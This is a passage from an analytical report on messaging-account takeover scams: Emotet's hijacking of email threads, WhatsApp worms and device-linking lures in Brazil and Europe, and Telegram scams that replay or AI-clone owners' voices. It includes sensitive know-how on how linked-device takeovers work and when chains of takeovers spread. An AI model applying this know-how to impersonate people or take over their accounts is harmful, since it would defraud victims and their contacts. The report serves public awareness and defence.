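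Emotet forged the sender shown on its emails. Infected computers sent them through mail accounts whose passwords Emotet had probably stolen, but Kryptos Logic had not yet seen an account that belonged to the displayed sender. A message could therefore go out through one victim's account under another victim's name. The recipient saw the right name and conversation, but a mail server that checks where a message came from could have rejected it.

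The method also put confidential emails on the computers of strangers in other countries, because an infected computer had to receive the stolen conversation before it could send a reply. Kryptos Logic warned that an organisation with an Emotet infection might have to treat it as a data breach and notify the people affected.

### A real conversation under a stock sentence

The text that Emotet added above each stolen thread was short and generic. Kryptos Logic published 55 versions, 45 in English and ten in German, and 22 of the English ones are copies of others with an added line about a printer-friendly attachment. Typical examples are "Please see attached" and "Attached is your confidential docs." One template announces a bank transfer, with an amount that varies, and a German one has a space for the recipient's name or email address. The most artful begins "I know we chatted recently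 about this", which suits almost any exchange.

None of these lines responds to the emails below it or copies the way the supposed sender writes. If two colleagues had been arguing about a delivery date, the next message might be a cheerful "Please see attached and thanks!" Emotet automatically stole emails, chose a thread, forged the sender and sent the message, but it took the wording from a list of stock phrases.

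Unit 42's *Case Study*, by the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, follows one such reply on 3 September 2020. All times are in UTC:

- At 15:35, the owner of an Outlook account received a genuine email from someone with a Yahoo address, who was answering an earlier message.
- At 16:31, Emotet infected the Outlook user's computer.
- At 16:34, the computer sent Emotet's operators 13.9 kilobytes of encoded data. Its other uploads mostly held less than one kilobyte, so this one almost certainly contained the email.
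- At 18:22, the Yahoo user received a reply in the Outlook user's name, with the genuine exchange below it and an infected Word document attached.

The process took one hour and 51 minutes from infection to reply. The forged email probably came from, or passed through, a computer in Brazil. The attached document contained macros (small programs that run inside a document) that would have installed Emotet on the Yahoo user's computer as well.

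According to Unit 42, Emotet tended to pick a victim's most recent emails to reply to because they were the most likely to fool someone. People may still be expecting a reply to a recent email. If the original email had several recipients, Emotet could pose as any of them, so someone who warned the apparent sender might be warning a person whose computer was not infected.

### Whether thread hijacking worked better

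Unit 42 calls thread hijacking "much more effective" than cruder methods, and Kryptos Logic calls it "extremely effective", but neither gives a click or infection rate. A fair test would send the same attachment under the same forged names and include the old conversation below it in only half the messages. Without such a test, nobody can separate the effect of the stolen thread from the effect of the familiar name, which accounted for the large difference in the Indiana experiment.

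The best evidence is indirect. In September 2020, 17 months after the first hijacked threads, Unit 42 was seeing significantly more of them. Emotet's operators could see how many new computers each kind of email infected, and would have had little reason to expand a method that failed. But once they had built the system, each extra reply took almost no effort, so even a small improvement would have justified expanding it.

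Police in eight countries took over Emotet's servers in January 2021, in an operation coordinated by the European agencies Europol and Eurojust. Emotet was back by that November and continued, with long breaks, into the spring of 2023. By then other criminals, including the operators of QakBot, another former banking trojan, had copied thread hijacking. The FBI and its partners dismantled QakBot's network in August 2023, but new QakBot emails appeared later that year.

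### Water Saci and the open WhatsApp session

Trend Micro's *Self-Propagating Malware Spreading Via WhatsApp, Targets Brazilian Users* (2025) gave Water Saci its name and called the malware SORVEPOTEL. The recipient gets a WhatsApp message from a friend or colleague with a compressed file named to look like a receipt, a budget or a document from a health app. The message includes a short request in Portuguese to download the file on a PC and open it. The file contains a shortcut that downloads the malware.

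Trend Micro takes the request to open the file on a PC as a sign that the attackers were more interested in companies than in individuals. Sophos' *WhatsApp Worm Targets Brazilian Banking Customers* treats it simply as a trick to keep people from opening the file on a phone. Sophos' reading is enough to explain the request, because SORVEPOTEL runs only on Windows and would need it whoever the targets were.

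The SORVEPOTEL malware spreads through WhatsApp Web, the version of WhatsApp that runs in a computer's browser after the owner approves it from their phone. If the malware finds a logged-in WhatsApp Web session on the infected computer, it uses legitimate browser automation software to send the same compressed file to all the owner's contacts and groups. The attackers don't need a login code, or to trick the owner into approving a new linked device as some other WhatsApp scammers do.

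Such a burst of messages looks like spam, so WhatsApp often suspends or bans the account. The owner can lose the account over messages the malware sent. The ban probably hurts the attackers less, because by then the file may have reached most of the contact list, and every contact who opens it on a suitable computer gives them another account.

The attackers wanted access to bank accounts. Trend Micro at first saw little sign of data theft and thought the malware was mainly meant to spread. In an update on 4 October 2025, it described a second component, Maverick, that watches the browser for the websites of Brazilian banks and cryptocurrency exchanges. When the victim opens one, Maverick can record keystrokes, freeze the screen behind a fake system update, or cover the real page with a fake password form. Maverick checks the computer's time zone, language, region and date format, and runs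 only if at least two of them match Brazil.

Water Saci's operators therefore make money differently from the scammers behind the Singapore loan requests and the Oasis ticket sales. They use the friend's account only to get the victim to open a file. They don't pose as the friend in a conversation about money, and the victim never knowingly pays anyone.

### How many computers it reached

Trend Micro had found 477 cases when it published its first report, 457 of them in Brazil. Government and public service organisations had the most infections. Sophos detected the first stage of the attack on more than 1,000 computers belonging to over 400 customers, in a campaign it says began on 29 September 2025.

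Each company sees only the computers that run its own products, so neither figure is a total, and the two may not measure comparable events. Sophos counted computers on which the malicious shortcut had started to work, and found the browser automation tool in only five infections and the banking trojan in none. Most of these computers may never have sent a message, perhaps because security software stopped the attack early or the malware's own checks ruled the computer out.

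The companies also do not know how many people received the file and ignored it. A few hundred infections could come from a persuasive message sent to a few thousand people or an unconvincing one sent to a million.

### Greetings with a name and a time of day

Within weeks, the attackers changed the message. Trend Micro's *Active Water Saci Campaign Spreading Via WhatsApp Features Multi-Vector Persistence* describes a version found on 8 October 2025 that sends each contact a greeting, then the file, then a closing line. The program adds the contact's name to the greeting and matches the wording to the time of day.

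The operators could also control the sending remotely. Before messaging each contact, the program checked whether they had ordered a pause, and afterwards it sent the operators statistics and a list of the people it had reached. They may therefore know whether greeting people by name gets more of them to open the file, but outside researchers have not measured this.

LevelBlue's *SpiderLabs IDs New Banking Trojan Distributed Through WhatsApp* describes a similar program that followed in November, which it calls Eternidade Stealer. Its message also combines "good morning", "good afternoon" or "good evening" with the contact's name, and its operators can replace the whole template remotely. It skips groups and business contacts because, LevelBlue says, individuals are more likely to fall for the message. One recipient passed on a copy while the researchers were still writing their report.

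This is minimal tailoring to the recipient. The name comes from the contact list, so a plumber saved as "João plumber" would presumably get a greeting to "João plumber". The program has no information about whether the owner normally says good morning to João, calls him something else or hasn't written to him for three years.

The security companies disagree about the boundaries between these campaigns. In December 2025, Trend Micro's *Unraveling Water Saci's New Multi-Format, AI-Enhanced Attacks Propagated via WhatsApp* analysed a Water Saci trojan that connects to the same server as Eternidade, so the two names probably cover overlapping activity. Trend Micro also thinks Water Saci is likely linked to Coyote, a Brazilian banking trojan that began spreading through WhatsApp early in 2025, but has not established that the same people run both.

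### Signs that AI helped with the code

The December analysis also contains the main evidence of AI in the campaign. The attackers had rewritten the program that messages the contacts, moving it from PowerShell, a language for automating Windows, to the general-purpose language Python. Trend Micro thinks a language model may have done much of the conversion, for several reasons:

- A description inside the new program states that it is a Python version converted from PowerShell, with support for the browsers Chrome, Edge and Firefox.
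- Other passages look like traces of an exchange in which someone asked an AI tool for improvements.
- The program prints colourful status messages with emojis, although it runs in the background where the victim will not see them. Programmers rarely take that trouble with a script of this kind, while language models often do.

Trend Micro calls this evidence circumstantial and accepts that it does not prove a language model was involved. The first item is the weakest, because a human programmer could label a converted program the same way. The emojis and the apparent requests for improvements are harder to explain without a chatbot, though a person could have written them too.

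If a model did help, the attackers gained a better delivery system. The old program worked only with Chrome, while the new one could use three browsers, send messages in batches and recover from more kinds of error. Otherwise, both versions collected the contacts, sent the file and reported back to the operators.

All of this evidence concerns code, and none of it suggests that a model wrote the Portuguese messages, chose what to tell each contact or read anything the victim had written. The criminals behind Water Saci probably used AI to spread malware from trusted accounts, but the case doesn't show that AI imitated the accounts' owners.

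### The successors of 2026

The Hacker News (2026) reported in May on a new trojan, TCLBANKER, that targets 59 Brazilian banking, payment and cryptocurrency sites. Elastic Security Labs assesses it to be a major update of the SORVEPOTEL and Maverick malware family (*TCLBANKER*). It spreads through WhatsApp Web and the victim's copy of Microsoft Outlook.

The operators set the text centrally, and Elastic Security Labs recovered the version in use in April. The WhatsApp message opens with "Hi, how are you?" in Portuguese, asks for a price quote, gives a link and adds that the document is best viewed on a desktop computer. This might seem plausible to a supplier but odd to a family member. The email begins with the Portuguese equivalent of "Dear Sir or Madam" and offers an electronic invoice. Neither text has a place for the recipient's name, so in this respect the newer malware is less personal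 than the October 2025 version.

TCLBANKER is more selective about recipients, leaving out groups and foreign numbers on WhatsApp. In Outlook it takes names and addresses from the contact list and from the senders of emails in the inbox. Its settings allowed up to 3,000 WhatsApp messages and 100 emails per session, with pauses that may make the sending look less automated. It is unclear whether the campaign infected many people. The web page behind the link was not yet working, and Elastic Security Labs concluded that the operators were still building the campaign. Its researchers would not be surprised if language models had helped with the code, but could not tell.

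Other criminals have also started using WhatsApp. Cowie's *WhatsApp compromise leads to Astaroth deployment* describes a separate Brazilian campaign first observed on 24 September 2025, five days before Water Saci began. SiliconANGLE's *Astaroth banking malware returns with WhatsApp-based worm targeting Brazil* (2026) covers a later report by the security company Acronis on the same long-running trojan, Astaroth. Earlier Astaroth campaigns relied on email and malicious websites, but the trojan now has a component that sends it to a victim's WhatsApp contacts.

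In June 2026, Kaspersky (2026) reported a campaign outside Brazil in which hijacked WhatsApp accounts sent malicious files to their contacts. About 80% of the observed infections were in Malaysia, according to CyberInsider, with other victims in Singapore, Taiwan and Vietnam. It was not known how the attackers had taken over the accounts, and no published evidence links them to Water Saci. The files posed as business and financial documents and came with no message, so the attackers relied entirely on the sender's name and the file name.

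In September 2026, security researchers demonstrated an attack that works without the recipient opening anything. TNW's *Researchers used AI to build a WeChat worm* describes a program that calls a user of the Chinese messaging app WeChat, takes over the account while the phone is still ringing, then calls the victim's contacts to take over their accounts too. Here too, AI helped to build the attack but was not used to persuade anyone. WeChat's owner, Tencent, has fixed the flaw, and there are no reports of criminals using it.

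### Why the newer malware can ignore old messages

The table compares what a recipient would have seen from Emotet and from three stages of the Brazilian malware.

| | Emotet, 2019–2020 | SORVEPOTEL, September 2025 | SORVEPOTEL, October 2025 | TCLBANKER, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Familiar name, forged | Genuine WhatsApp account | Genuine WhatsApp account | Genuine WhatsApp or email account |
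| Earlier conversation | Copied into the email | Already on the recipient's screen | Already on the recipient's screen | On the screen in WhatsApp, missing from the email |
| New text | One of a few dozen stock lines | One fixed message | Template with name and time of day | One fixed message per channel |
| Recipients | People in the stolen thread | All contacts and groups | Individual contacts | Brazilian contacts, and people who had emailed the victim |

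Emotet sent its forged emails from outside the victim's account, so it had to include the old conversation to make them look genuine. SORVEPOTEL sends messages from the victim's own account, so the Brazilian attackers automatically get much of what Emotet's operators had to steal, store and send around the world.

That explanation does not cover TCLBANKER's emails. The program reads senders' names and addresses from the victim's open inbox, but it writes each of them a new email instead of replying to their last one. Its operators may have thought the genuine address was enough, or may not have finished the work. Sending from the real account also gets past the server checks that could expose Emotet's forgeries.

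Malware that ignores the old messages still risks being caught, because sending identical files to hundreds of people gets the account banned, and relatives or coworkers can compare what they received. The chat history would show which contacts were waiting for a quote and which had never asked for one. Emotet's operators had similar material, since they copied up to six months of email from each mailbox. In the campaigns that Kryptos Logic and Unit 42 observed, they pasted the old emails below a stock sentence.

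## WhatsApp takeovers by vote requests and photo links

Water Saci's malware needed a Windows computer with WhatsApp Web already open. Two related campaigns take over WhatsApp accounts without malware by persuading owners to connect the attacker's browser to their account. One offers the recipient a photo, and the other asks for a vote in a child's competition. Both can give the attacker a copy of the owner's recent chats, which contain the private writing a model would need to imitate the owner.

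### From "I just found your photo" to "vote for Sofia"

The security company Gen first noticed the photo messages in Czechia. Gen's *GhostPairing Attacks* describes short, informal texts from hijacked accounts to local contacts, usually something like "Hey, I just found your photo!" The texts included a link with a Facebook-style preview. It opened a sparse page with Facebook's logo and colours and a prompt for visitors to verify themselves before seeing the picture. Gen named the method GhostPairing because the owner pairs the account with a device they do not know about.

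Infosecurity Magazine's *WhatsApp Scam Hijacks Accounts via Linked Devices Feature* treats the vote requests as a new pretext for the same technique, which Gen described in December 2025. But the pretext may be just as old, since Díaz Alcalá (2026), in *Cybercriminals infiltrate genuine WhatsApp conversations in Malaga via unupdated iPhones*, links to the same newspaper's November 2025 report of a Spanish police warning about "Vote for my child" messages.

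Over the next year, similar requests turned up in several countries:

- In February 2026, the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory Involving The Compromise Of Whatsapp Accounts* (2026) warned of requests to vote for a "friend's" child in a dance competition.
- In May, the NCSC's *Week 21* (2026) reported messages in Switzerland, often in Italian or German, about a friend's daughter called Sofia. They claimed that voting would end soon and take less than a minute.
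- In August, Malwarebytes' *WhatsApp account takeover scam asks you to “vote for my friend”* (2026) listed a ballet performance, a dog competition and a school event among the themes.
- In September, a German consumer advice centre published Verbraucherzentrale NRW's *Bitte stimme für die Tochter meiner Freundin ab*, about a girl who could supposedly win a dance course.
- On 20 October, a wave began in Catalonia in which the girl was called Sophie or Eliska and hoped for a scholarship, according to Barna News' *WhatsApp Vote Scam Targets Catalan Users* (2026). Dutch users had already been getting similar messages for days, as NPO Radio 1's *Een verzoek op WhatsApp zorgt al dagen voor problemen* reported.

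No published evidence shows that one group is behind all of these takeovers. Gen found the same page layout on many photo sites and concluded that attackers were probably buying a ready-made kit. Unconnected criminals could therefore be running nearly identical scams.

Both lures require little of the target. Jan-Willem Bullee, who studies phishing at the University of Twente, told NPO Radio 1 that a successful trick fits into the target's daily life. Many parents do ask their friends for votes. The "friend's daughter" version is also harder to check than a claim about the sender's own daughter, because few people know the children of all their friends' friends. The attacker can send this message to an entire contact list without reading any chats.

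### How owners let the attacker in

WhatsApp allows people to use one account on several devices. To add a laptop, the owner can use the phone to scan a QR code on the laptop's screen, or type a short code into the WhatsApp app. The photo and vote pages disguise this procedure as a security check. In the version Gen saw most often, it goes like this:

1. The recipient opens the link and sees a page about the photo or the vote.
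2. The page asks for the recipient's phone number.
3. The page displays a code and tells the recipient to enter it in WhatsApp to see the photo or confirm the vote. A genuine WhatsApp notification appears on the phone as well.
4. The recipient enters the code, and WhatsApp adds the attacker's browser to the account as a linked device.

People are used to logging in to a company's website by typing in a code the company texts to their phone. In this scam, an unknown website shows the code, and the user types it into WhatsApp. Someone who wants to see a photo or help a child can easily miss the difference.

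Gen considers QR codes a fringe method because most people open the link on the same phone they would need to scan the code, but the Singapore police and the NCSC both describe fake voting pages with QR codes. Someone who reads the message on a computer can easily scan the code with their phone.

The owner's phone keeps working because linking adds a device without removing one. It remains the account's main device, and the attacker's browser gets the same access as a laptop the owner had linked. Malwarebytes points out that the owner receives no email about a password reset or a failed login. The browser does appear under "Linked devices" in WhatsApp's settings, but people who have never linked a laptop have little reason to look there.

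WhatsApp disconnects linked devices if the owner doesn't use the app on the phone for 14 days. According to Notebookcheck, this only helps against devices that nobody uses any more. If the owner opens WhatsApp every day, the attacker's browser stays connected.

Some voting pages ask for the six-digit code that WhatsApp sends by text message. The Swiss victims could often choose between entering this code and scanning a QR code. The six-digit code lets the scammer register the account on a new phone, as in the older scam in which a "friend" asks the victim to forward a code. An account can have only one main phone, so WhatsApp logs the owner out.

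A WhatsApp account may be compromised even if the app still works normally on the owner's phone. The NCSC says victims of either method immediately lose access to their account, but its recovery advice includes separate steps for people whose app still works, and Gen and Malwarebytes both say the owner may not notice linking for a long time. Being locked out is therefore a sign of the text-message method.

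### A chain of takeovers in Jamaica

In June 2026, the Jamaica Gleaner interviewed two men who had lost their WhatsApp accounts, probably through the text-message method, since neither could get back in. The article does not mention a vote or a photo, but it shows how such a chain of takeovers affects a circle of friends.

The first man, in his 40s, answered a message from someone he trusted. Soon afterwards, his account was sending messages to people throughout his contact list. The second man, a friend from the community in his 60s, replied to one of these messages and lost his own account. "I don't know why he sent me that message," he told the newspaper.

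Worried friends and relatives called the older man constantly, and he spent much of a day assuring people that he had not written to them. The younger man was waiting for a rebate and feared that the intruder would interfere with it, because his accounts were connected to his phone. His phone company told him to wait seven days to see whether he could get WhatsApp back, which matches the NCSC's explanation that owners have to wait a week if the intruder has set a PIN.

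The Gleaner also obtained an exchange in which the person controlling a hijacked account asked one of its contacts for US$820 through the payment service Zelle. The sender mentioned a problem with a bank account and promised to repay the money the next day. The contact tried to check by calling, which was a good test, but nobody answered. The scammer avoided the call with everyday excuses, first writing "Can't talk now. Call me later," and then claiming to be in a Zoom meeting and asking for a text instead.

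Hardly any of these incidents had been reported to the authorities. Two of the three police commanders the newspaper contacted had heard of similar incidents but had no formal reports. The head of Jamaica's cyber incident response team had seen no recent rise in WhatsApp hijackings. The interviews are too few to measure how widespread the scam was, but they show that many people can know about a scam before it appears in any official count.

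### What the attacker can read

The two kinds of takeover differ greatly in how much they help someone imitate the owner with AI. The NCSC explained in 2023 that registering the account on a new phone does not reveal earlier messages, which stay on the owner's phone.

A newly linked device receives past messages. Meta (2021) describes how the phone encrypts a bundle of messages from recent chats and sends it to the new device, then sends the key in a separate encrypted message. The new device unpacks the bundle and stores the messages in its own database. MITRE ATT&CK's *Linked Devices* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, says that WhatsApp transfers messages automatically after the owner scans the QR code, while Signal lets the owner choose whether to transfer old messages.

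WABetaInfo, a website that examines test versions of WhatsApp, found that the app copies up to one year of text messages to linked devices. WhatsApp's end-to-end encryption does not keep these messages from the attacker, because it stops outsiders from reading messages sent between the devices in a conversation, and the attacker's browser has become one of those devices.

The NCSC's 2026 bulletin says that both methods give attackers the message history, which seems to contradict its 2023 bulletin. The 2023 explanation is more convincing for the text-message method because it gives a reason and fits Meta's description, in which the old messages come from the owner's phone. A newly registered phone has nowhere to get them unless the attacker can also restore one of the owner's backups. The 2026 bulletin may have described the worst case for both methods together.

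| | Registration by text-message code | Linked device |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's phone | Logged out | Works as before |
| Earlier messages | Stay on the owner's phone | Recent chats, up to a year of text |
| New messages | From contacts only, while the owner is locked out | From contacts and from the owner |
| How the owner finds out | Cannot use WhatsApp | From contacts, or by checking the list of linked devices |
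| How the attacker loses access | The owner registers the phone again | The owner removes the device |

The third row matters as much as the second. After a takeover by registration code, the owner can no longer write from the account, so the attacker sees friends' messages but gets no new examples of the owner's style. A linked device lets the attacker read the owner's new messages for as long as it stays connected.

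If an account owner sends 20 text messages a day, a copy of one year's chats would contain about 7,300 of their messages, each in its original conversation. It would also contain the friends' replies, which give the attacker samples of the friends' writing even if their accounts have not been taken over. Removing the linked device stops the attacker from receiving new messages, but the attacker keeps any already saved elsewhere.

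### When a chain of takeovers grows

Neither Gen nor the authorities have published the share of recipients who open these links or go on to link a device. Gen says only that some people click and some do not. An illustrative calculation with invented numbers shows why these shares matter:

new accounts per hijacked account = contacts messaged × share who open the link × share of those who complete the linking

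If the attacker messages 150 contacts from each hijacked account, and 5% of them open the link and 10% of those complete the linking, then each account leads to 150 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.75 new ones. Starting with 1,000 accounts, the attacker gains 750 in the first round, about 560 in the second and fewer in each later round. The chain ends after adding about 3,000 accounts.

If 10% open the link, each account leads to 1.5 new ones. The same 1,000 accounts then yield 1,500 in the first round, 2,250 in the second, and more than 57,000 in the tenth. With the other two numbers unchanged, the chain grows if more than about 6.7% of contacts open the link.

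These are averages, and luck plays a large part when the attacker starts with only one account. Even at an average of 1.5, there is a 22% chance that none of the 150 contacts completes the linking. Including bad luck in later rounds, the chain has about a 42% chance of dying out. But a chain that shrinks can still be profitable, since each of the first 1,000 accounts brought in three more on average.

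The calculation leaves out several things that would change the result:

- Friends share many of their contacts. After a few rounds, the messages increasingly reach people who have already seen the request or lost their accounts, so growth slows.
- People warn each other, as the second Jamaican man's friends did, and WhatsApp can restrict accounts that send many identical messages.
- Some people have far more contacts than others. They are in more address books, so they are more likely to receive the message, and they pass it on to more people if they fall for it. This makes the chain grow faster than the average suggests.
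- Attackers can also write to groups, or use the same account again with a different lure.

The closest real figure comes from the 2018 study of hijacked work email accounts. Among attackers who took over any further accounts, the median was one new account for every 542 colleagues contacted. At that rate, 150 contacts would yield about 0.28 new accounts. People are often closer to their WhatsApp contacts than to their colleagues, so the rate on WhatsApp could well be higher, but nobody has measured it.

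Near the threshold, a modest improvement in the message has a large effect. If imitating the owner's style raised the share of people who open the link from 5% to 10%, a shrinking chain would start to grow. Imitation would probably raise the second share less, because by then the recipient has left the chat and is following instructions on a fake page. A clearer page might help the attacker as much as a better imitation of the friend.

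### How attackers have used the chats

According to the Singapore police, scammers used the hijacked accounts either to send the voting request to the owners' contacts or to ask those contacts for money. Owners found out when friends told them about the unusual requests. No one had reported a loss by 10 February. The police count of 391 such scams in the first half of 2026 does not separate takeovers through linked devices from other kinds.

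Attackers who gain access to real conversations may make little use of them, as a group of cases in Malaga shows. Díaz Alcalá reports that the attackers got into WhatsApp through outdated iPhones, without the owner clicking anything, and opened a hidden second session. They could see the owner's list of chats and write in existing threads. One owner, Félix, found out when his partner phoned to ask whether he was all right. Someone using his account had asked her for €1,000, claiming that his balance had dropped to zero and promising to repay her the next day. Félix found no trace of the conversation on his own phone.

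He assumed that someone had cloned his SIM card, so he replaced the card and changed his phone number. His banks and the social security office then blocked his access for security reasons. According to *WhatsApp starts logging out iPhone users on older iOS versions* (Markovic, 2026), WhatsApp has since begun logging out compromised accounts and will require iPhone users with vulnerable software to update it.

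The request to Félix's partner was generic enough to have gone to anyone, and so were the messages sent from the account of a second victim, a woman from Malaga. They began with "Can you help me?" and then claimed that her phone had broken and she was in a shop buying a new one. Several relatives and friends found the first message odd enough to call her. The attackers had the genuine account and thread, but they used stories much like those in the "Hi Mum" scam, whose senders know nothing about the family.

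The Express Tribune's *Experts urge regular phone updates amid surge in WhatsApp account hijacking* (2026), an article by Türkiye's Anadolu news agency, says attackers can mimic how an account's owner chats. Neither the article nor the two experts it quotes give an example. The claim resembles the warning from St Petersburg police that scammers continue from a real message history. Neither source says whether the scammers used AI.

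The clearest evidence that attackers copy messages through linked devices comes from espionage. MITRE ATT&CK records that Star Blizzard, a Russian state-backed hacking group, connected victims' WhatsApp accounts to its own systems to extract their messages. Another Russian group, Sandworm, did something similar with Signal accounts on phones captured on the battlefield. These groups wanted the information in the chats, and MITRE ATT&CK does not report that they used it to imitate anyone.

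Gen warns of more than it observed. It says someone who reads whole conversations could learn how the owner talks, which people matter most to the owner and what would get a reaction. It also warns that voice notes and photos could later be used for extortion or deepfakes, and notes that the buyer of a phishing kit could set different texts for different regions or even individual recipients. But the photo messages it collected were short and nearly identical, and it describes no case in which an attacker used the old chats to write a new message. Mitchell (2026), in *WhatsApp GhostPairing attack gives intruders access*, reports Gen's later view that criminals are moving from quick thefts towards lasting access.

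Attackers who spread these scams widely are likely to lose access to the account. When every contact receives a vote request, some soon call the owner about it, and the owner may then find and remove the linked device. An attacker who wanted to study the owner's writing would do better to send nothing for several weeks, then write to one or two well-chosen people. Such an attack would be much harder to notice than a mass vote request, so the lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that it does not happen.

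## Telegram takeovers that reuse or clone the owner's voice

In the Malaga cases, the attackers had access to real WhatsApp threads but still sent generic requests for money. Scammers who take over accounts on Telegram, a messaging app popular in Russia and Ukraine, have made more use of the chats they find, especially the owner's voice messages. Telegram keeps ordinary chats on its own servers, so anyone who logs in to an account can open its whole history, which may include years of recordings.

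### New voice messages made from old ones

In January 2024, people who had encountered a new version of the scam contacted the Russian news outlet RBC. www1.ru's *Telegram Hacking with AI*, a summary of RBC's report, describes attackers who used an AI service to turn voice messages from an owner's private chats into new recordings with the owner's voice and some of the owner's expressions. The attackers sent these to contacts and group chats with a request for money. To make the request look genuine, they could add photos of a passport or bank card from the same chats. Telegram had not answered RBC's questions.

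prog.world's *Deepvoice = Deep Trouble*, a translated analysis by the makers of the security training service Start AWR, gives more detail. The attackers got into accounts through fake votes and fake offers of Telegram's paid version. They downloaded the owner's voice messages and, if there were too few, looked for more speech on social networks. Some sent a fake recording straight away. Others first picked up an old conversation in text and kept the recording for the moment when the contact began to doubt them. They also prepared spare clips to answer objections.

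The attackers sometimes also sent a picture of a bank card. A Telegram bot generated it with the owner's name on it, which would have reassured a contact who checked the name, but the card number was for the scammers' own account at another bank.

A voice-cloning program is trained on recordings of many speakers to learn how voices differ. From a short sample of a new voice, it identifies the features that make that voice recognisable and can then turn any text into speech in that voice. In the live version that Start AWR describes, the scammer speaks into a microphone and the program converts the speech to text. It then uses the text to build a spectrogram of the stolen voice, which charts how strong each pitch is at each moment, and turns the spectrogram into sound.

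Start AWR lists four successful attacks from the first months of 2024. Two people lost 40,000 and 100,000 roubles (roughly $450 and $1,100) after voice messages on Telegram, and a third lost 100,000 after a voice message on an unspecified service. The largest loss, 275,000 roubles, followed a phone call to an 11-year-old girl, so it was not a Telegram takeover. The examples come from victims who spoke to the media, and they do not show how many contacts ignored such a message.

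*Мошенники начали подделывать голоса амурчан* (Белолипецкий, 2026), an article in the regional newspaper Amurskaya Pravda, describes a more recent case reported by police. A woman in the town of Zeya in Russia's Far East lost her account on 10 August 2026 after following a link to a vote that seemed to come from her sister. Her friends and relatives then received written requests for 10,000 roubles and voice messages in which she appeared to ask for the money, and some of them paid. She found out several days later, when people began calling to ask whether someone had hacked her page. The police had not yet decided whether to open a criminal case and gave no total for the losses.

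They attribute the recordings to AI, but the article does not explain how they know. An owner who is sure she never recorded a message can rule out a replay, but a scammer could still have joined words cut from several of her old recordings. Cloning is the more likely explanation when the request names a sum and a reason, because the old recordings would seldom contain all the right words.

In dev.ua's *AI in the hands of fraudsters*, Ukraine's National Police describe the same method, in which scammers send short AI-made voice messages to all the contacts of a hijacked Telegram account. Scammers can also fake a voice without recordings from the chats. The Russian bank VTB told TASS that faked voices of relatives and bank employees were the key fraud trend of 2025, and that the recordings came from social media.

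### Genuine recordings, replayed

By September 2024, Russian banks were reporting a simpler method. According to NEWS.am, the scammers read a hijacked account's conversations, chose a suitable contact and wrote to that person, often about something the contact had already discussed with the account's owner. They then sent copies of the owner's old voice messages as proof of identity. After that they asked for money, for example a one-day loan to pay the rent.

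NEWS.am says scammers used to generate recordings with AI and now reuse the owner's real ones. Start AWR gives the opposite order, saying scammers first cut clips from existing recordings and later moved to AI. Neither source gives figures, and scammers have probably used both methods at the same time.

A scammer who replays an old voice message can only use what the owner said on another occasion. But the recording doesn't need to mention money if the scammer types the request. A few seconds of "Hi, I'm on my way home, I'll write to you later" would make the owner appear to be on the other end, so the scammer mainly has to find a clip that fits the conversation.

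The table compares the methods. Its entries are mostly inferences from how each method works, because nobody has published a test of which gets more people to pay.

| | Replayed recording | Generated recording | Live voice conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the scammer needs | A suitable old message | A voice sample and a cloning tool | The same, and a person to do the talking |
| Likeness to the owner | Exact | Close, with fewer audible errors in short clips | Depends on the tool and the connection |
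| Can name the sum and the reason | Only by luck | Yes | Yes |
| Can answer a question | No | With another clip | Yes |
| Use on many contacts | Needs a fitting clip for each conversation | One clip can go to everyone | One call at a time |

Cloning is therefore most useful to a scammer who wants to send one spoken request to hundreds of people, or who expects questions. For a careful approach to one person, a genuine clip may work better and is free. An expert named Malinka told the investigative outlet VSquare in February 2026 that a clone needs 30 seconds of speech. Malinka expects attackers to get it the easiest way they can, such as from a YouTube video or a public talk. A hijacked account with saved voice messages already contains samples.

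The same reasoning applies to text. A person can skim a chat, notice that the owner writes in lower case and never uses full stops, and type three convincing sentences. If that takes ten minutes per contact, a scammer needs 25 hours to write to 150 contacts, while a language model could draft all the messages in minutes. A scammer who picks only the two or three most promising contacts saves little time by using a model.

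Start AWR found that the clips victims had shared with the media lasted no more than ten seconds. Short clips leave less room for mistakes in tone and rhythm, and street noise can hide the rest. Asking for a longer message might expose a fake, but Start AWR points out that a contact who thinks a friend is in trouble may find it tactless to ask. The Amur police suggest calling the friend over the ordinary phone network or asking a question to confirm their identity, but two of their examples, a pet's name and a family nickname, may well appear in the stolen chats.

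### Video "circles"

Telegram users can also send short round video messages, called circles. *Not in Their Own Voice* (www1.ru, 2024) reports that the Bank of Russia warned in August 2024 of fake videos that appear to come from friends and relatives. The bank advised people to look for monotonous speech, sound defects and unnatural facial expressions. Better fakes show fewer of these signs, and a small, brief circle gives the viewer little to examine.

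www1.ru's *Scammers are deceiving Russians through Telegram "circles" on behalf of birthday people* describes a loss from the following year. A friend of a woman who had just held a birthday party received a video message in which the woman appeared to ask for 20,000 roubles (about $250) for the photographer, saying she could not make the payment herself. Two banks rejected the friend's transfer as suspicious, but a third let it through. When the friend went back to the chat, the messages were gone, and the bank said it could not return the money.

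The request suited the occasion, just as the Oasis tickets had suited Lauren Jones, but luck is a weaker explanation here because the scammer apparently knew about the party. Dmitry Anikin of the security company Kaspersky told www1.ru that attackers use topics from earlier correspondence, along with emotional appeals and faked voices or videos.

Komersant Ukrainian's *Fake circles* (2025) reports that in April 2025, Ukraine's interior ministry described attackers who edited the owner's earlier video messages into a monologue asking for money. That could mean a deepfake, an AI-made imitation of someone's face or voice, or ordinary cutting and dubbing, which doesn't require AI.

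Officials in the Russian region of Tatarstan heard in spring 2025 that scammers were increasingly using AI-made videos of relatives. *Дипфейки, дропперы и вирусы* (2025), an account of the briefing, gives no number of cases. It reports that older methods remained the most profitable, and that almost half of the thefts in the second half of 2024 involved malware that gave criminals control of the victim's phone.

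### The friend whose emoticons looked right

One Ukrainian case involves writing style as well as voice and video. In late 2024, a woman in the Rivne district told police she had been chatting with a close friend on Telegram. According to dev.ua's *In the Rivne region, fraudsters robbed a woman by creating a deepfake*, the wording and emoticons were typical of her friend. An audio message then asked for a loan, and a video seemed to confirm that the request came from her friend. Because the friend did volunteer work, the woman did not wonder what the money was for and sent 4,000 hryvnias (about $100). When the scammers asked for more, she called her friend and discovered the fraud.

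It is unclear from the police account who or what wrote the text. A language model could have imitated the friend from the stolen chat, but so could a person who read it and copied her favourite emoticons. Some of the earlier messages may have been genuine. As with Lauren Jones's friends, the familiar account may have made ordinary sentences sound like the friend. The victim also received the audio and video before she paid, so the case is not evidence that the writing persuaded her.

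### A warning about copied punctuation

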